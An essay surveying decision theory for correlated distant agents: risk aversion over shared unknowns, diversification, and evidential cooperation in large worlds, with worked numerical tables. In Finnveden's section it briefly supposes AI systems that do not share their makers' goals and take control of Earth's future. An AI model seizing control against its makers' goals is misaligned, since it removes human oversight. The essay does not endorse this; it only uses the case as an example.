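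Tomasik also considers whether simple physical processes might suffer. The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, and there are about 10^10 people on Earth. If each atom had more than 10^−70 times a person's sentience, the atoms would matter more in total than the people. He takes this seriously because he thinks consciousness is a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a process becomes too simple to count as conscious. Empty space may also keep fluctuating long after the last minds are gone. If a civilisation could permanently change how much suffering those fluctuations contained, he thinks this would matter more than any number of good deeds repeated across simulations.

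Sandberg and Manheim argue that nothing we do now can affect what happens so late in the universe's history, except an act that destroyed space itself by making the vacuum collapse into a different state. Tomasik acknowledges that the fluctuations may not even occur, because Sean Carroll and colleagues have proposed that undisturbed empty space doesn't produce them. Even if they do occur, nobody can say which would be painful, so we have no idea which changes would help. Tomasik nevertheless suggests devoting about a quarter of one's work to the most speculative scenarios, including this one, which seems like a lot for a problem without even a rough test of success.

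### When the limit changes the best action

Hardly anyone has written about how this limit could connect the fortunes of distant agents. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate how it could.

Let *B* be the most happiness that a unit of energy can produce. If two plans both use energy for hedonium, and one gets 50% of the maximum while the other gets 30%, the first is better whatever *B* is. Uncertainty about *B* also makes no difference if neither plan's payoff depends on *B*. The uncertainty matters when one payoff rises with *B* and the other doesn't, as in a choice between promoting hedonium and treating a disease today.

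Suppose *B* is 1 with probability 0.99 and 10,000 with probability 0.01. An agent can choose between an option worth 0.5 × *B* and a fixed option worth 10.

| | *B* is 1 (99%) | *B* is 10,000 (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option that depends on *B*** | 0.5 | 5,000 | 50.5 |
| **Fixed option** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The option that depends on *B* has about five times the expected value, so an agent who maximises expected value takes it. But there is a 99% chance that *B* is 1, in which case every agent in the universe who reasoned this way gets a twentieth of what the fixed option would have given. A million such agents would then achieve a total of 500,000 instead of 10 million. There is a 1% chance that they achieve 5 billion.

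If *B* is instead drawn independently for each agent, with the same probabilities, each agent still has a 99% chance of doing worse than with the fixed option. But about 10,000 of the million agents will have a high *B*, and the total will almost certainly be between 49 and 52 million. An altruist who cares about the total can therefore be confident that the gamble will beat the fixed option. Even with only a thousand agents, the chance that the gamble produces a higher total is 99.95%. If the agents share one value of *B*, that chance stays at 1% however many agents there are.

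The expected total is the same in both cases, so the difference matters only to agents who mind the risk of a bad total. CDT and EDT agents who care only about expected value both take the gamble, because it has the higher expected value whether they count one payoff or a million.

Research into *B* would reduce that risk. An agent who learned its value before choosing would take the fixed option if *B* was 1 and the other option if it was 10,000. Every agent would then get at least 10, and the expected value would be 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 59.9, so the knowledge would be worth up to 9.4 to each agent. If the choice can wait, it may be better to study minds first.

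These results also depend on using ordinary human experience as the unit of measurement. If we used the maximum instead, the first option would always be worth 0.5, while the fixed option would be worth 10 or 0.001, with an expected value of 9.9, so the fixed option would look better. Human experience seems the more sensible unit, because we have experienced it and not the maximum. Forethought criticises a similar choice of unit in comparisons between moral theories. If we set the unit by the value of the best feasible future, learning that the universe was a billion times larger would make familiar benefits count for almost nothing under theories that value scale.

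### Ways to decline the gamble

One might refuse to let unlikely extremes decide what to do. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines two arguments for the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be better than any ordinary good, and finds neither persuasive. Even if both arguments fail, the view could still be true, and a 1% chance is not tiny. In the example, the gamble has the higher expected value as long as the chance of a high *B* is above 0.19%.

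Sandberg and Manheim offer a reason to ignore extremely small probabilities. If someone gives an event a probability of 10^−100, no evidence they could realistically gather would convince them that it had happened, so it seems absurd to choose a gamble on it over a certain gain. This argument might rule out wagers on the most extreme values of *B*, but it does not apply to a 1% chance.

Sandberg and Manheim also make a point that fits the example better, though they are discussing the possibility that physics is wrong and value is infinite. Someone might prefer $100 for certain to a 60% chance of $200, but take the gamble when expecting many similar choices, because the wins and losses would average out. They observe that this argument cannot apply to a single question about which physical laws hold. It cannot apply to a finite *B* either, because a million distant agents who gamble on it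 are all betting on the same fact.

Another reply is to put an upper bound on the value of good outcomes. For instance, the value of the universe could be *x*/(*x* + 100), where *x* is the average payoff per civilisation. This rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If all the agents take the fixed option, the value is 0.091. If they all gamble on a shared *B*, the expected value is only 0.015, because a payoff of 5,000 counts for little more than a payoff of 500. If *B* is drawn separately for each agent, the average payoff is almost certain to be close to 50.5, and the value is about 0.34. Agents with this bound therefore gamble only if their draws are independent.

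The bound matters only if it is low enough to affect the payoffs at stake. If we replace 100 in the formula with a million, gambling on the shared *B* is again about five times as good as the fixed option.

Forethought argues that a bound on the value of the whole universe would make little practical difference to us, because any one civilisation changes the total so slightly that its contribution counts almost in proportion to its size. This holds for a CDT agent, which considers only the change it causes. If it expects the other civilisations to take the fixed option, it should gamble. If it expects them to gamble, it should take the fixed option, because a high *B* would mean that the universe was already close to the maximum. An EDT agent whose choice every other civilisation matches compares 0.091 with 0.015 and takes the fixed option. Forethought's argument doesn't apply to this agent,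 because its choice is evidence about a large change in the total.

A bound is harder to defend for suffering than for happiness. Forethought considers a view that values the two separately and limits how bad suffering can be. In a world already near that limit, the view could imply that a little more happiness is worth adding a vast amount of suffering. Forethought therefore finds any meaningful lower bound implausible. Someone who accepts an upper bound but no lower one can turn down gambles on extreme happiness, but must still give full weight to a 1% chance that suffering can be 10,000 times as bad.

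## When the same task is equally hard everywhere

A task may be equally hard for distant civilisations, just as they may share a limit on happiness. Aligning a powerful AI, for example, might be manageable for anyone who tries, or so hard that almost nobody succeeds. If a task depends on mathematics, its difficulty cannot vary from place to place. For instance, no civilisation can find a fast method for solving some kind of problem if none exists.

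A shared difficulty can make all attempts at a task fail together, which matters to anyone averse to risk. Many people would rather save one life for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 101, although a risk-neutral person would take the gamble because it saves slightly more lives on average. Some philosophers argue that an altruist with enough copies should choose as a risk-neutral person would, however cautious they are. The argument works if the gambles succeed or fail independently, but not if they all depend on the same unknown fact.

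### Ten thousand long shots

Michael St. Jules points out that voting, or one person's work to prevent extinction, may be unlikely to change anything locally but likely to make a large difference across all the agents who choose alike. This follows from the law of large numbers: as the number of independent gambles with the same odds grows, their average result approaches the expected value. An agent who counts what its copies do therefore faces very little risk, so risk aversion hardly affects its choice.

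Suppose 10,000 copies each choose between a task with a 1% chance of producing 1 unit of value and a safe option that always produces 0.0009 units. The safe option produces 9 units in total if every copy takes it. If they all attempt the task instead and their outcomes are independent, the expected total is 100 units with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will almost certainly be far above 9.

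We can represent risk aversion by valuing a total at its square root, so that 100 units count for only ten times as much as 1 unit. The sure total of 9 is then worth 3, and the independent attempts are worth about 10. An agent who considered only its own result would value the attempt at 0.01 and the safe option at 0.03, so it would play safe. If it considered the total instead, attempting would be the better choice with as few as ten independent agents.

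As a correction, St. Jules notes that the results of distant agents' actions also depend on common factors, such as how difficult AI alignment is, whether similar minds are conscious and how much their welfare matters. Correlated agents may also share biases. We must therefore assume a particular value for each factor, apply the law of large numbers under that assumption, and then combine the answers for different values, weighted by how probable those values are.

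For instance, suppose the task has a 10% chance of being feasible, and each agent who attempts a feasible task has an independent 10% chance of success. Each agent's overall chance is still 1%. But about 1,000 agents succeed if the task is feasible, and none do if it isn't. Having many agents evens out their individual luck, but there is still a 90% chance that they all fail. In the extreme case, all 10,000 succeed or fail together.

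| How the results depend on one another | Expected total | Standard deviation | Value to the risk-averse agent | Equally good sure total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Feasible with probability 0.1, then independent | 100 | 300 | 3.2 | 10 |
| All succeed or fail together | 100 | 995 | 1 | 1 |

A risk-neutral agent attempts the task in all three cases. The risk-averse agent attempts it if the results are independent, narrowly prefers to attempt it in the middle case, and takes the safe option if everyone succeeds or fails together. More generally, if *q* is the probability that the task is feasible and the expected total stays at 100, the risk-averse agent values the attempt as much as a sure total of about 100*q*. It therefore prefers the attempt to the sure 9 whenever *q* is above 9%.

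Adding agents doesn't change this. With a million of them, every total, including the sure one, is a hundred times as large, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true of the wager on EDT that MacAskill and colleagues describe.

These figures assume that the agents produce all the value in the universe. If it also contained a million units of value that they could not affect, even the gamble in which they all succeed or fail together would be worth about eleven times as much as the sure 9. As with a bound on value, changes that are small compared with the total matter almost in proportion to their size. Shared risk therefore matters most to an agent whose copies control a large part of what it cares about.

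### Risk aversion over a lifetime and across a universe

A similar argument applies to the many decisions in one person's life. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares two ways to donate $50. Paying for surgery is certain to cure one person of blindness, while lobbying a government to fund sanitation has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. Someone who makes this choice often enough, with independent results, will almost certainly help more people by lobbying every time. Under a rule called resolute choice, each decision should follow the best overall plan, so even a cautious donor should lobby.

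Wilkinson proves that this reasoning works for many attitudes to risk, but he also finds exceptions. A donor who values the number of people cured at its square root should pay for surgery every time unless they will face the choice more than 2,540 times. For a more cautious donor, who uses the logarithm instead, the threshold is about 5,060. Under some attitudes, the donor should never switch to lobbying. And however many decisions a person makes, some possible choice has high enough stakes for caution to matter. A leader deciding whether to start a war cannot rely on thousands of later decisions to offset a bad outcome. Wilkinson concludes that risk aversion can still matter in the long run, partly because the rare decisions it changes are often the most important ones.

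An EDT agent with infinitely many copies has no such limit on repetitions. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that this agent must be risk-neutral in practice when it makes moral decisions. Like MacAskill and colleagues, he compares infinite worlds by adding up value over larger and larger regions. If infinitely many copies take independent gambles, the option with the higher expected value is certain to produce the better world. Even the most cautious agent prefers that option when the alternative is certain to produce a worse world. Wilkinson leaves readers to decide whether to give up risk aversion or treat the result as a reason to reject EDT.

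Wilkinson also considers gambles that are not independent. A theorem that Sergei Bernstein proved in 1927 extends the law of large numbers to them, provided their outcomes become uncorrelated as the agents get further apart. He thinks this condition is very plausible, because the outcome of a choice here should be weaker evidence about outcomes further away.

The condition fails if the task is equally hard for all the agents but they don't know how hard it is. In the middle case above, any two agents' results have a correlation of 1/11, whether the agents are neighbours or 10^100 light years apart. As the number of agents grows, the average result approaches 0.1 if the task is feasible and is 0 if it isn't, instead of approaching 0.01. In an infinite universe, attempting the task therefore has a 10% chance of leading to a better world than playing safe and a 90% chance of leading to a worse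 one. EDT alone doesn't settle that choice, so an agent's attitude to risk still matters.

A commenter on Wilkinson's paper raised this objection and listed other facts that would be just as relevant to distant agents, such as how prone powerful individuals are to catastrophic conflict. The best option may depend on such a fact, and the option with the highest expected value may be among the worst for some of the fact's possible values. The commenter still thought that having many correlated agents was a reason to be somewhat less risk-averse. That seems right, because having many agents removes the part of the risk that comes from individual luck.

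### Wanting to make the difference oneself

The agents discussed so far care about the total, whoever produces it. Many donors care about the difference they make themselves, and dislike the risk that their own gift will achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that people with this kind of risk aversion can together produce a worse result than they could have had, even if they all want to help.

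In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky one saves either four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of them succeeds. Each prefers the safe project because he might save nobody with the risky one. Together they save four lives and do the harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have saved four lives and done no harm.

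Rio's and Renzo's results are perfectly opposed, but independent results can lead to an even greater loss. If each of the 10,000 agents cared only about the difference it made itself, and valued that difference at its square root, they would all take the safe option and produce 9 units in total instead of about 100. Greaves and colleagues note that people avoid this outcome if they are averse to risk in the difference they make together. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent with copies naturally thinks in terms of this combined difference.

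*Better difference-making views* argues that aversion to risk in one's own difference also favours doing nothing. Suppose a coin is tossed, and a tornado will strike on heads if you do nothing and on tails if you act. The chance of a tornado is the same either way. If you were averse to this kind of risk, you would give more weight to the harm your action might cause than to the equal harm it might prevent, so you would do nothing even if acting brought a small extra benefit. This objection is especially strong for decisions with large and unpredictable side effects, which probably include most decisions about the far future.

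One could defend the preference as part of wanting a meaningful life. If a donation to prevent extinction turns out to have changed nothing, the donor may feel the sacrifice was wasted. Greaves and colleagues accept that this may explain many people's feelings. They doubt that the preference makes sense for someone who finds meaning in being benevolent, because it leads that person to choose what is worse for others.

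Agents who all care about the total can still get a bad result if they differ in how much risk they accept. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, Hong is risk-averse about the number of lives saved, while Liu is risk-neutral. The table shows the lives saved if a coin lands heads or tails, with numbers chosen to fit the example.

| | Liu chooses A | Liu chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Hong chooses A** | 50 or 150 | 1 or 201 |
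| **Hong chooses B** | 98 for certain | 49 or 149 |

Hong prefers B whatever Liu does, because it brings the two possible totals closer together. Liu also prefers B whatever Hong does, because it raises the expected total by 1. So both choose B and save 49 or 149 lives, one fewer than if both had chosen A. Exact copies can't get into this situation, but distant civilisations with the same values and different attitudes to risk could.

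### Shared risk in evolution

Natural selection can work against risks that a whole population shares. Suppose that every animal of one type has an even chance of leaving one or three offspring, independently of the others, and then dies. A large population of this type doubles each generation. In a second type, all the animals leave one offspring in bad years and three in good years, which are equally common. Over one bad and one good year, the first population grows fourfold and the second threefold. If they start at the same size, after 20 generations with ten good years the first is about 18 times as large as the second, although the average number of offspring is the same for both types.

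Arthur Robson established the general result in 1996. Heller and Robson's *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) explains that a population grows faster in the long run under independent risk than under shared risk, so natural selection should make animals more averse to shared risk. In the example, the second type multiplies by about 1.73 per generation in the long run, so a type that always left 1.8 offspring would outgrow it, but would not outgrow the first type.

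This result depends on how reproduction works. Robatto and Szentes found in 2017 that the difference disappears if births happen continuously and neither fertility nor mortality depends on age. Under those conditions, if a population's growth rate switches between 1% and 3% a year and spends half its time at each, the population grows by about 2% a year in the long run, just as it would if each member's rate varied independently.

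Heller and Robson add a third kind of risk, in which offspring inherit their parent's good or bad luck. In one of their examples, a birth rate is 5% with probability 10% and zero otherwise, so the average is 0.5%. If families rarely switch rates, the lucky families come to make up most of the population, and its growth rate approaches 5%. Correlation between parents and offspring therefore speeds up growth, although correlation within a generation can slow it.

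The comparison with distant civilisations is limited. Shared risk harms the second type because growth multiplies, so a bad year reduces the number of parents in every later generation. The achievements of civilisations that never meet add up, and one civilisation's failure does not reduce what another can build on. Robson's result may help explain why people dislike risks that affect everyone at once, but it gives a risk-neutral altruist no reason to avoid them.

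In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) study populations whose members choose between shared and independent risks. They find that long-run growth is highest when members differ in how cautious they are. On a standard scale where 0 is risk-neutral and the square root used above is 0.5, spreading members evenly between 0 and 2 brings growth close to that maximum.

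### Diversifying across copies

Copies all make the same decision, so they can't agree that some will gamble while others play safe. But they can all decide to choose at random. Suppose the task is feasible with probability 0.1, and each of the 10,000 agents attempts it with probability 0.57 and otherwise takes the safe option. If the task is feasible, they produce about 570 units. If it isn't, the roughly 4,300 who played safe still produce about 4. The risk-averse agent values this mixture at 4.2, higher than if they all did the same thing.

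| How the results depend on one another | All play safe | All attempt | Best chance of attempting | Value of that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Feasible with probability 0.1, then independent | 3 | 3.2 | 57% | 4.2 |
| All succeed or fail together | 3 | 1 | 10% | 3.1 |

The random events must be independent too. Coins tossed in distant galaxies land independently, but a random-number program that starts from the same seed will give every copy the same answer. Once the coins have landed, the agents are no longer exact copies and could reconsider. Here they have no reason to, because they all want the best total and the mixture already provides it. A CDT agent with the same values can also follow the mixture if it expects the others to, since switching alone would barely change the expected value.

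However, randomising lowers the expected total in the middle case from 100 to about 61. A risk-neutral agent should therefore make the attempt and accept the shared risk, even though everyone will probably fail. Randomising would also be a mistake in a project like the earlier launch example, which fails unless every participant joins in.

Diversifying sometimes doesn't lower the expected total. Suppose a task has two methods, exactly one of which works, and each is equally likely to be the right one. An agent who uses the right method produces 1 unit. If all 10,000 agents use the same method, they produce either 10,000 units or none, and the risk-averse agent values that gamble at 50. If each tosses a coin to choose a method, about 5,000 succeed whichever method is right, and the value rises to 71. The expected total is 5,000 either way, so an agent with any aversion to a bad total would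 prefer the coin. If one method has a 60% chance of being right, the best policy for the risk-averse agent is to use it with probability 69%, which lowers the expected total from 6,000 to about 5,400.

Diversifying this way helps only agents that care about the total. An agent concerned about its own risk of achieving nothing doesn't benefit from tossing the coin, because it still has an even chance of picking the wrong method.

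Investigating before choosing may be even better, as with the limit on happiness. In the middle case, agents who knew whether the task was feasible would produce about 1,000 units if it was and take the sure 9 if it wasn't. The risk-averse agent values this at 5.9, compared with 4.2 for the best mixture. But copies would share any mistake in their research, so an agent that doubts its own methods may still want to leave part of the choice to chance.

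## How common each set of values is among distant agents

An agent that chooses for its exact copies doesn't have to decide whose values to promote, because they all share the same values. But most distant agents who reason somewhat as we do may have different values. Under ECL, we should promote their values too, because doing so is evidence that they promote ours. How much we should give up for them depends on how common each set of values is among such agents, which is another shared parameter.

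### Why promote values one doesn't hold?

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduced ECL with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each receive a letter. A player who replies "C" adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other 19, and a player who replies "D" adds $5 to their own. Each player gets $5 if everyone replies "D" and $38 if everyone replies "C". EDT recommends "C" for the same reason that it recommends cooperating with a copy.

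Distant agents can play a similar game with the things they value. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a little more, which it values at 1, or build a thriving society that other agents would value at 100. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art lives in a world full of both art and suffering, and could relieve the suffering with little effort. If each does what the other values, both are better off. This works only for agents who care what happens in places they will never reach, so someone who wants only to reduce suffering on Earth would gain nothing from it.

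Suppose each cooperator can either produce *g* units of value by its own standards or give *b* units to each of *k* cooperators chosen at random. If they all choose alike, each one that helps can expect to be helped *k* times, so helping is better when *kb* > *g*. The number of cooperators doesn't matter, because a larger group has more potential helpers but also more potential recipients. In the Evidentialist's Wager, by contrast, every similar agent's choice added to the stakes.

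In ECL, an agent can have reason to help others who could never help it, if doing so is evidence that a third party will help it. It doesn't have to check for cheats, since agents whose choices are unrelated to its own would defect whatever it did. In acausal trade, by contrast, agents predict or simulate one another, and the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that a party usually wants to verify that the other is cooperating. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents ignore the reasoning behind ECL. If a billion others each become 1% more likely to cooperate, that is still 10 million more cooperators.

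Oesterheld argues that all the cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, without favouring their own. An agent that favoured its own utility would sometimes refuse to give up 10 units to provide another agent with 11. Two agents who each face such a choice would both gain if both gave up the 10 units.

He recommends that altruists promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also recommends making sure that our descendants practise ECL, since they will be better at working out what distant agents want. Campaigning for one's own values looks less useful, because it is evidence that others are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

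### Treutlein's model

Treutlein divides agents into types, each with its own values and circumstances. An agent of type *t* assigns a probability *p*(*t*′|*t*) to any other agent's being of type *t*′. If *u*(*t*′, *t*) is the value that an agent of type *t*′ produces by the standards of type *t*, and there are *n* agents, then the expected utility for an agent of type *t* is:

*u*(*t*, *t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*).

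The first term is what the agent produces for itself. The sum covers all types, including its own, and gives what it expects from everyone else. When *n* is large, the first term hardly matters. A compromise therefore benefits type *t* if

Σ *p*(*t*′|*t*) × (extra value from *t*′) > *p*(*t*|*t*) × (value its own type gives up),

where the sum now covers only the other types. If an agent is certain that everyone shares its type, the left side is zero and it has nobody to trade with.

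The model assumes that each agent adds to the total separately, which suits total utilitarians but not average utilitarians. It also assumes that all the agents would have the same beliefs if they didn't know their own type. Treutlein warns that the analysis could fail without that assumption.

Treutlein identifies stable compromises using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of dependency equilibria, mentioned in the launch example. In the copies' dilemma, it is a dependency equilibrium for both players to send if each believes that the other would make the same choice. If a player is certain to send, ordinary conditional probabilities given that they keep are undefined. Spohn therefore gives every action a nonzero probability and lets the probabilities of the unchosen actions shrink towards zero.

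Treutlein proves that an arrangement is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when each pursues only its own values. Cooperation can therefore be consistent with EDT, but this result barely narrows down what to do. Suppose there are two equally common types, and the value an agent produces for either type is proportional to the square root of the resources it spends on that type's values. Every agent could then give 1%, 50% or 100% of its resources to the other type's values, and all three arrangements would be dependency equilibria.

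Agents who can't communicate need a reason to expect the same compromise. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. In the symmetrical example, this is an even split. Nobody bargains in ECL, but the solution follows from a few plausible axioms, so it could serve as a focal point, an option that people independently choose because it stands out. The suggestion is reasonable, but other bargaining solutions also follow from axioms, so the problem isn't solved.

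### One's own values as a sample

An agent's own values are evidence about how common those values are among distant agents, even if it knows nothing else about them. Suppose there are two types of agent, A and B, with different values, and every frequency of type A from 0% to 100% is equally likely. An agent who then learns that it is an A should raise its estimate of the frequency of As from 1/2 to 2/3, because it was more likely to be an A if As are common. For that agent, the probability that a random other agent differs from it falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A B reasons the same way and concludes that Bs are probably the majority. As and Bs therefore reach opposite conclusions, although sharing an unknown usually leads distant agents towards the same conclusion.

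Let *q* be the probability that another agent differs, and let each agent give a share *s* of its resources to the other type's values. With square-root returns, an agent expects (1 − *q*)√(1 − *s*) + *q*√*s* from each of the others. The best share is

*s* = *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²).

This is also the Nash bargaining solution in Treutlein's version of the example. The table shows how the result depends on what the agents believed about the frequency before taking their own values into account.

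| Belief about the frequency of type A | Chance another agent differs | Best share to give | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Any frequency equally likely, then nine agents of each type observed | 48% | 45% | 35% |
| Any frequency equally likely | 33% | 20% | 12% |
| Either 10% or 90% | 18% | 5% | 2% |

The average estimate for type A is 50% in every row, so the result changes with how uncertain the agents are. An agent that knows how common each type is learns nothing about this from its own values, but one that suspects nearly everyone wants the same thing should conclude that its own values are probably the common ones. Better evidence can therefore make cooperation more attractive, but it has to come from independent cases. People disagree about values, but they share a planet and an evolutionary history, so a hundred of them provide much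 less evidence than a hundred independent observations would.

When *q* is small, the gain is about *q*²/2, so halving *q* cuts the gain to a quarter. Armstrong earlier called this a "double decrease". If agents with other values are half as common, there are half as many to give help, and each gives about half as much.

The decrease is slower when returns diminish faster. In a model that Treutlein bases on Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", value rises with the logarithm of resources. The best share to give is then *q*, so it falls from 50% to 33% when *q* falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If each agent has a billion units of resources and a single unit is worth nothing, the gain falls from 93% to 45%. Setting the zero point of value at a different amount of resources would change these percentage gains but not the shares.

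Cooperation on these terms can still leave one side worse off. If everyone gives 20% under square-root returns, type A loses whenever it makes up more than 81% of all agents. At 90%, type A ends up about 6% worse off than without cooperation, while type B gets nearly five times as much as it would without it. A type A agent should expect about a 35% chance of being on the losing side. Adding more agents doesn't reduce that risk, and the same is true of other shared unknowns.

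### Reasoning from before one knew one's values

The 20% share assumes that agents treat their own values as evidence. A UDT agent of type A still wants what As want, but it chooses the policy that looked best before it had that evidence. At that point, As and Bs were equally common in expectation, so the best share was 50%.

As in the ticket example, the difference comes from double counting. An EDT agent that updates on being an A counts worlds with many As twice. Under the original probabilities, giving 50% brings a gain of 41% and giving 20% brings a gain of 34%. Once an agent knows its type, these gains fall to 6% and 12%, respectively. Either policy is better than not cooperating, so the disagreement is about how much to give.

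Oesterheld favours the updateless policy because information can make everyone worse off. In one of his examples, a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells each player in Hofstadter's game that nearly all the others will reply "D". Each player then has no reason to reply "C", so the prediction comes true. If they had all committed beforehand to replying "C" whatever they were told, they could have expected better news. Oesterheld thinks agents who reason correctly should act as if they had made such commitments, including ones they never had a chance to make.

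DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), rejects this. He cares about the world that actually exists, and sees no independent reason to do what an earlier self would have wanted. In the example, an A who gives 50% is partly insuring against worlds where As are rare, even though it now has reason to think those worlds are less likely. The disagreement is hard to resolve because each side judges the policies by probabilities the other considers irrelevant.

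Imagining that one might have held other values can lead to different splits, depending on how likely each set of values is assumed to be. Oesterheld mentions an "original position", in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. If they were equally likely to be any agent, they would more often belong to the larger type, which gains less from sharing, so in the two-type example they would choose 20%. If they were equally likely to hold either set of values, however common each was, they would choose 50%. Anyone who appeals to impartiality therefore has to specify whether they are treating agents or sets of values equally.

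### When one set of values is more common

The same question arises when everyone knows the frequencies. In another of Treutlein's examples, 75% of agents belong to one type and 25% to the other, again with square-root returns. The table compares each type's expected result per agent in the universe under his Nash bargaining solution and two simpler compromises.

| Compromise | Share of all resources for the minority's values | Majority's result | Minority's result |
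|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Equal weight to each set of values | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Equal weight to each agent | 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 15% | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Giving the two sets of values equal weight leaves the majority worse off than it would be without cooperation, so the majority has no reason to take part. Treutlein makes a similar, more general objection to compromises that add up everyone's utilities on a common scale. Such a scale is also hard to justify, because multiplying an agent's utilities by 100 changes none of its own choices but makes that agent dominate the sum.

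Under the Nash bargaining solution, members of the minority spend about 85% of their resources on the majority's values. They still end up about 56% better off, because the majority is far larger and spends 15% of its resources on the minority's values. The majority gains about 23%.

With more than two types, even this compromise can be unstable, because some types might do better by leaving it and cooperating only with one another. A deal between two types can also harm a third. Treutlein shows that a stable compromise always exists if agents who consider leaving expect the worst reasonable response from everyone else, but may not exist if they expect the others to go back to pursuing their own values.

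### When agents have different evidence

Agents may also disagree about how common each set of values is because they have seen different things. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* and *Asymmetric ECL with Evidence* discuss unequal cases. A simple exchange between two types of agent, A and B, shows why such cases are difficult. Suppose each agent has many opportunities to give up 1 unit of value by its own standards to produce *b* units by the other type's. Type-A agents believe that half of all agents are type B, but type-B agents believe that only a tenth are type A.

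If the As use a fraction *y* of their opportunities and the Bs use a fraction *z*, an A gains when *bz* > *y*. A B gains when *by* > 9*z*, because it expects nine Bs to make the sacrifice for every A that helps. Both conditions can hold only if *b* is above 3, the square root of 9. If *b* is 4, both types gain only when *y* is between 2.25 and 4 times *z*.

A one-for-one exchange would fail here, even though it looks fair and would suit the As. To find terms that work, the As must know both how common Bs are and how common Bs think As are. If the As guess wrong, the Bs won't take part, and the As will have made sacrifices that gain them nothing.

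### Rules of thumb

Nobody could calculate such terms for every type in the universe. Lukas Gloor, in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, suggests that people follow "cooperation heuristics" instead. A simple one is to help other cooperators' values when this takes little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them for small gains. Another is to work on projects that are good by several sets of values, even if they aren't the top priority under any of them.

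Gloor lists many ways cooperators can differ besides how common their values are. For example, some values are harder to promote than others, and some are too obscure for most agents to know about. If everyone did whatever satisfied the most value systems, agents whose values are rare or hard to promote could lose out every time and would have no reason to cooperate. A good heuristic must therefore include noticing when one is unusually well placed to help a neglected set of values.

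He also warns against "superrationalizing", or following a different rule from the one you think you follow. For example, people with popular values might decide that a rough calculation is good enough and expect everyone else to decide the same. They may have chosen it only because it favours their values. People with rare values don't share that motive, so the choice is poor evidence of what they will do. The same applies to someone with rare values who decides that cooperators should take special care of minorities.

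This makes cooperation harder to exploit but also harder to practise. Gloor thinks it is reasonable to doubt that humans can get the details accurate enough to gain anything.

### How much ECL adds

Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* estimates how much more we should care about other civilisations' values because of ECL. His main example is work on AI systems that don't share our goals. If such a system takes control of Earth's future, it may still matter whether it is spiteful towards other civilisations or willing to compromise with them.

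Even without ECL, we might care about distant civilisations' values to the extent that they overlap with ours. Let *f* be the average overlap, so that a benefit to a random civilisation's values is worth *f* times an equal benefit to our own. Let *d* be the strength of our correlation with civilisations that don't share our values, relative to those that do. In Finnveden's model, ECL raises the value of the benefit from *f* to

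*f* + *d*(1 − *f*).

ECL changes nothing if *d* is 0, but if *d* is 1, we should care as much about a random civilisation's values as about our own.

Finnveden gives a one-third chance that he will end up with simple values, such as maximising pleasure, which he guesses a third of evolved civilisations would share. Otherwise he expects to hold complex values and to care about other civilisations' values a tenth as much as his own. These guesses give an *f* of about 18%. He has almost no idea what *d* is and picks one third. A benefit to a random civilisation is then worth 45% of a benefit to ourselves, about 2.5 times as much as without ECL. He thinks further work would probably put this factor between 1.5 and 10.

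ECL can greatly increase the weight we give other civilisations' values without changing our priorities much. If *f* were 0.1% and *d* were 1%, that weight would rise 11-fold, but only from 0.1% to 1.1% of the weight we give our own values. ECL makes the most difference to people who initially care little about others' values and whose decisions correlate strongly with those of agents who hold them.

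The model leaves out civilisations that care only about their own region, since they have no reason to cooperate. Finnveden also considers cooperating with distant AI systems that don't share their makers' goals. He guesses that these AIs control no more civilisations than evolved species do and that our choices are less closely linked to the AIs' choices than to those of evolved species, so including the AIs would at most double the result.

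*Implications of ECL* applies the same reasoning to people on Earth. Those who mainly want to create good futures and those who mainly want to prevent suffering should care more about each other's values, because both groups probably have counterparts elsewhere.

### Do we correlate with agents who want something else?

Sceptics dispute Finnveden's quantity *d*. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that ECL may not change what humans or early AI systems should do, and probably doesn't change what advanced superintelligences should do either. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents should plausibly expect to be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Cooperating with agents who share one's values mostly means pursuing one's own goals.

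In Treutlein's model, a weaker correlation has the same effect as a lower frequency. The table again uses the case where an agent expects one third of the others to differ from it. The gains include only what correlated agents produce.

| Correlation with agents who differ | Share to give, square-root returns | Gain | Share to give, logarithmic returns | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as with one's own type | 20% | 12% | 33% | 45% |
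| One third as strong | 2.7% | 1.4% | 14% | 14% |
| One tenth as strong | 0.2% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

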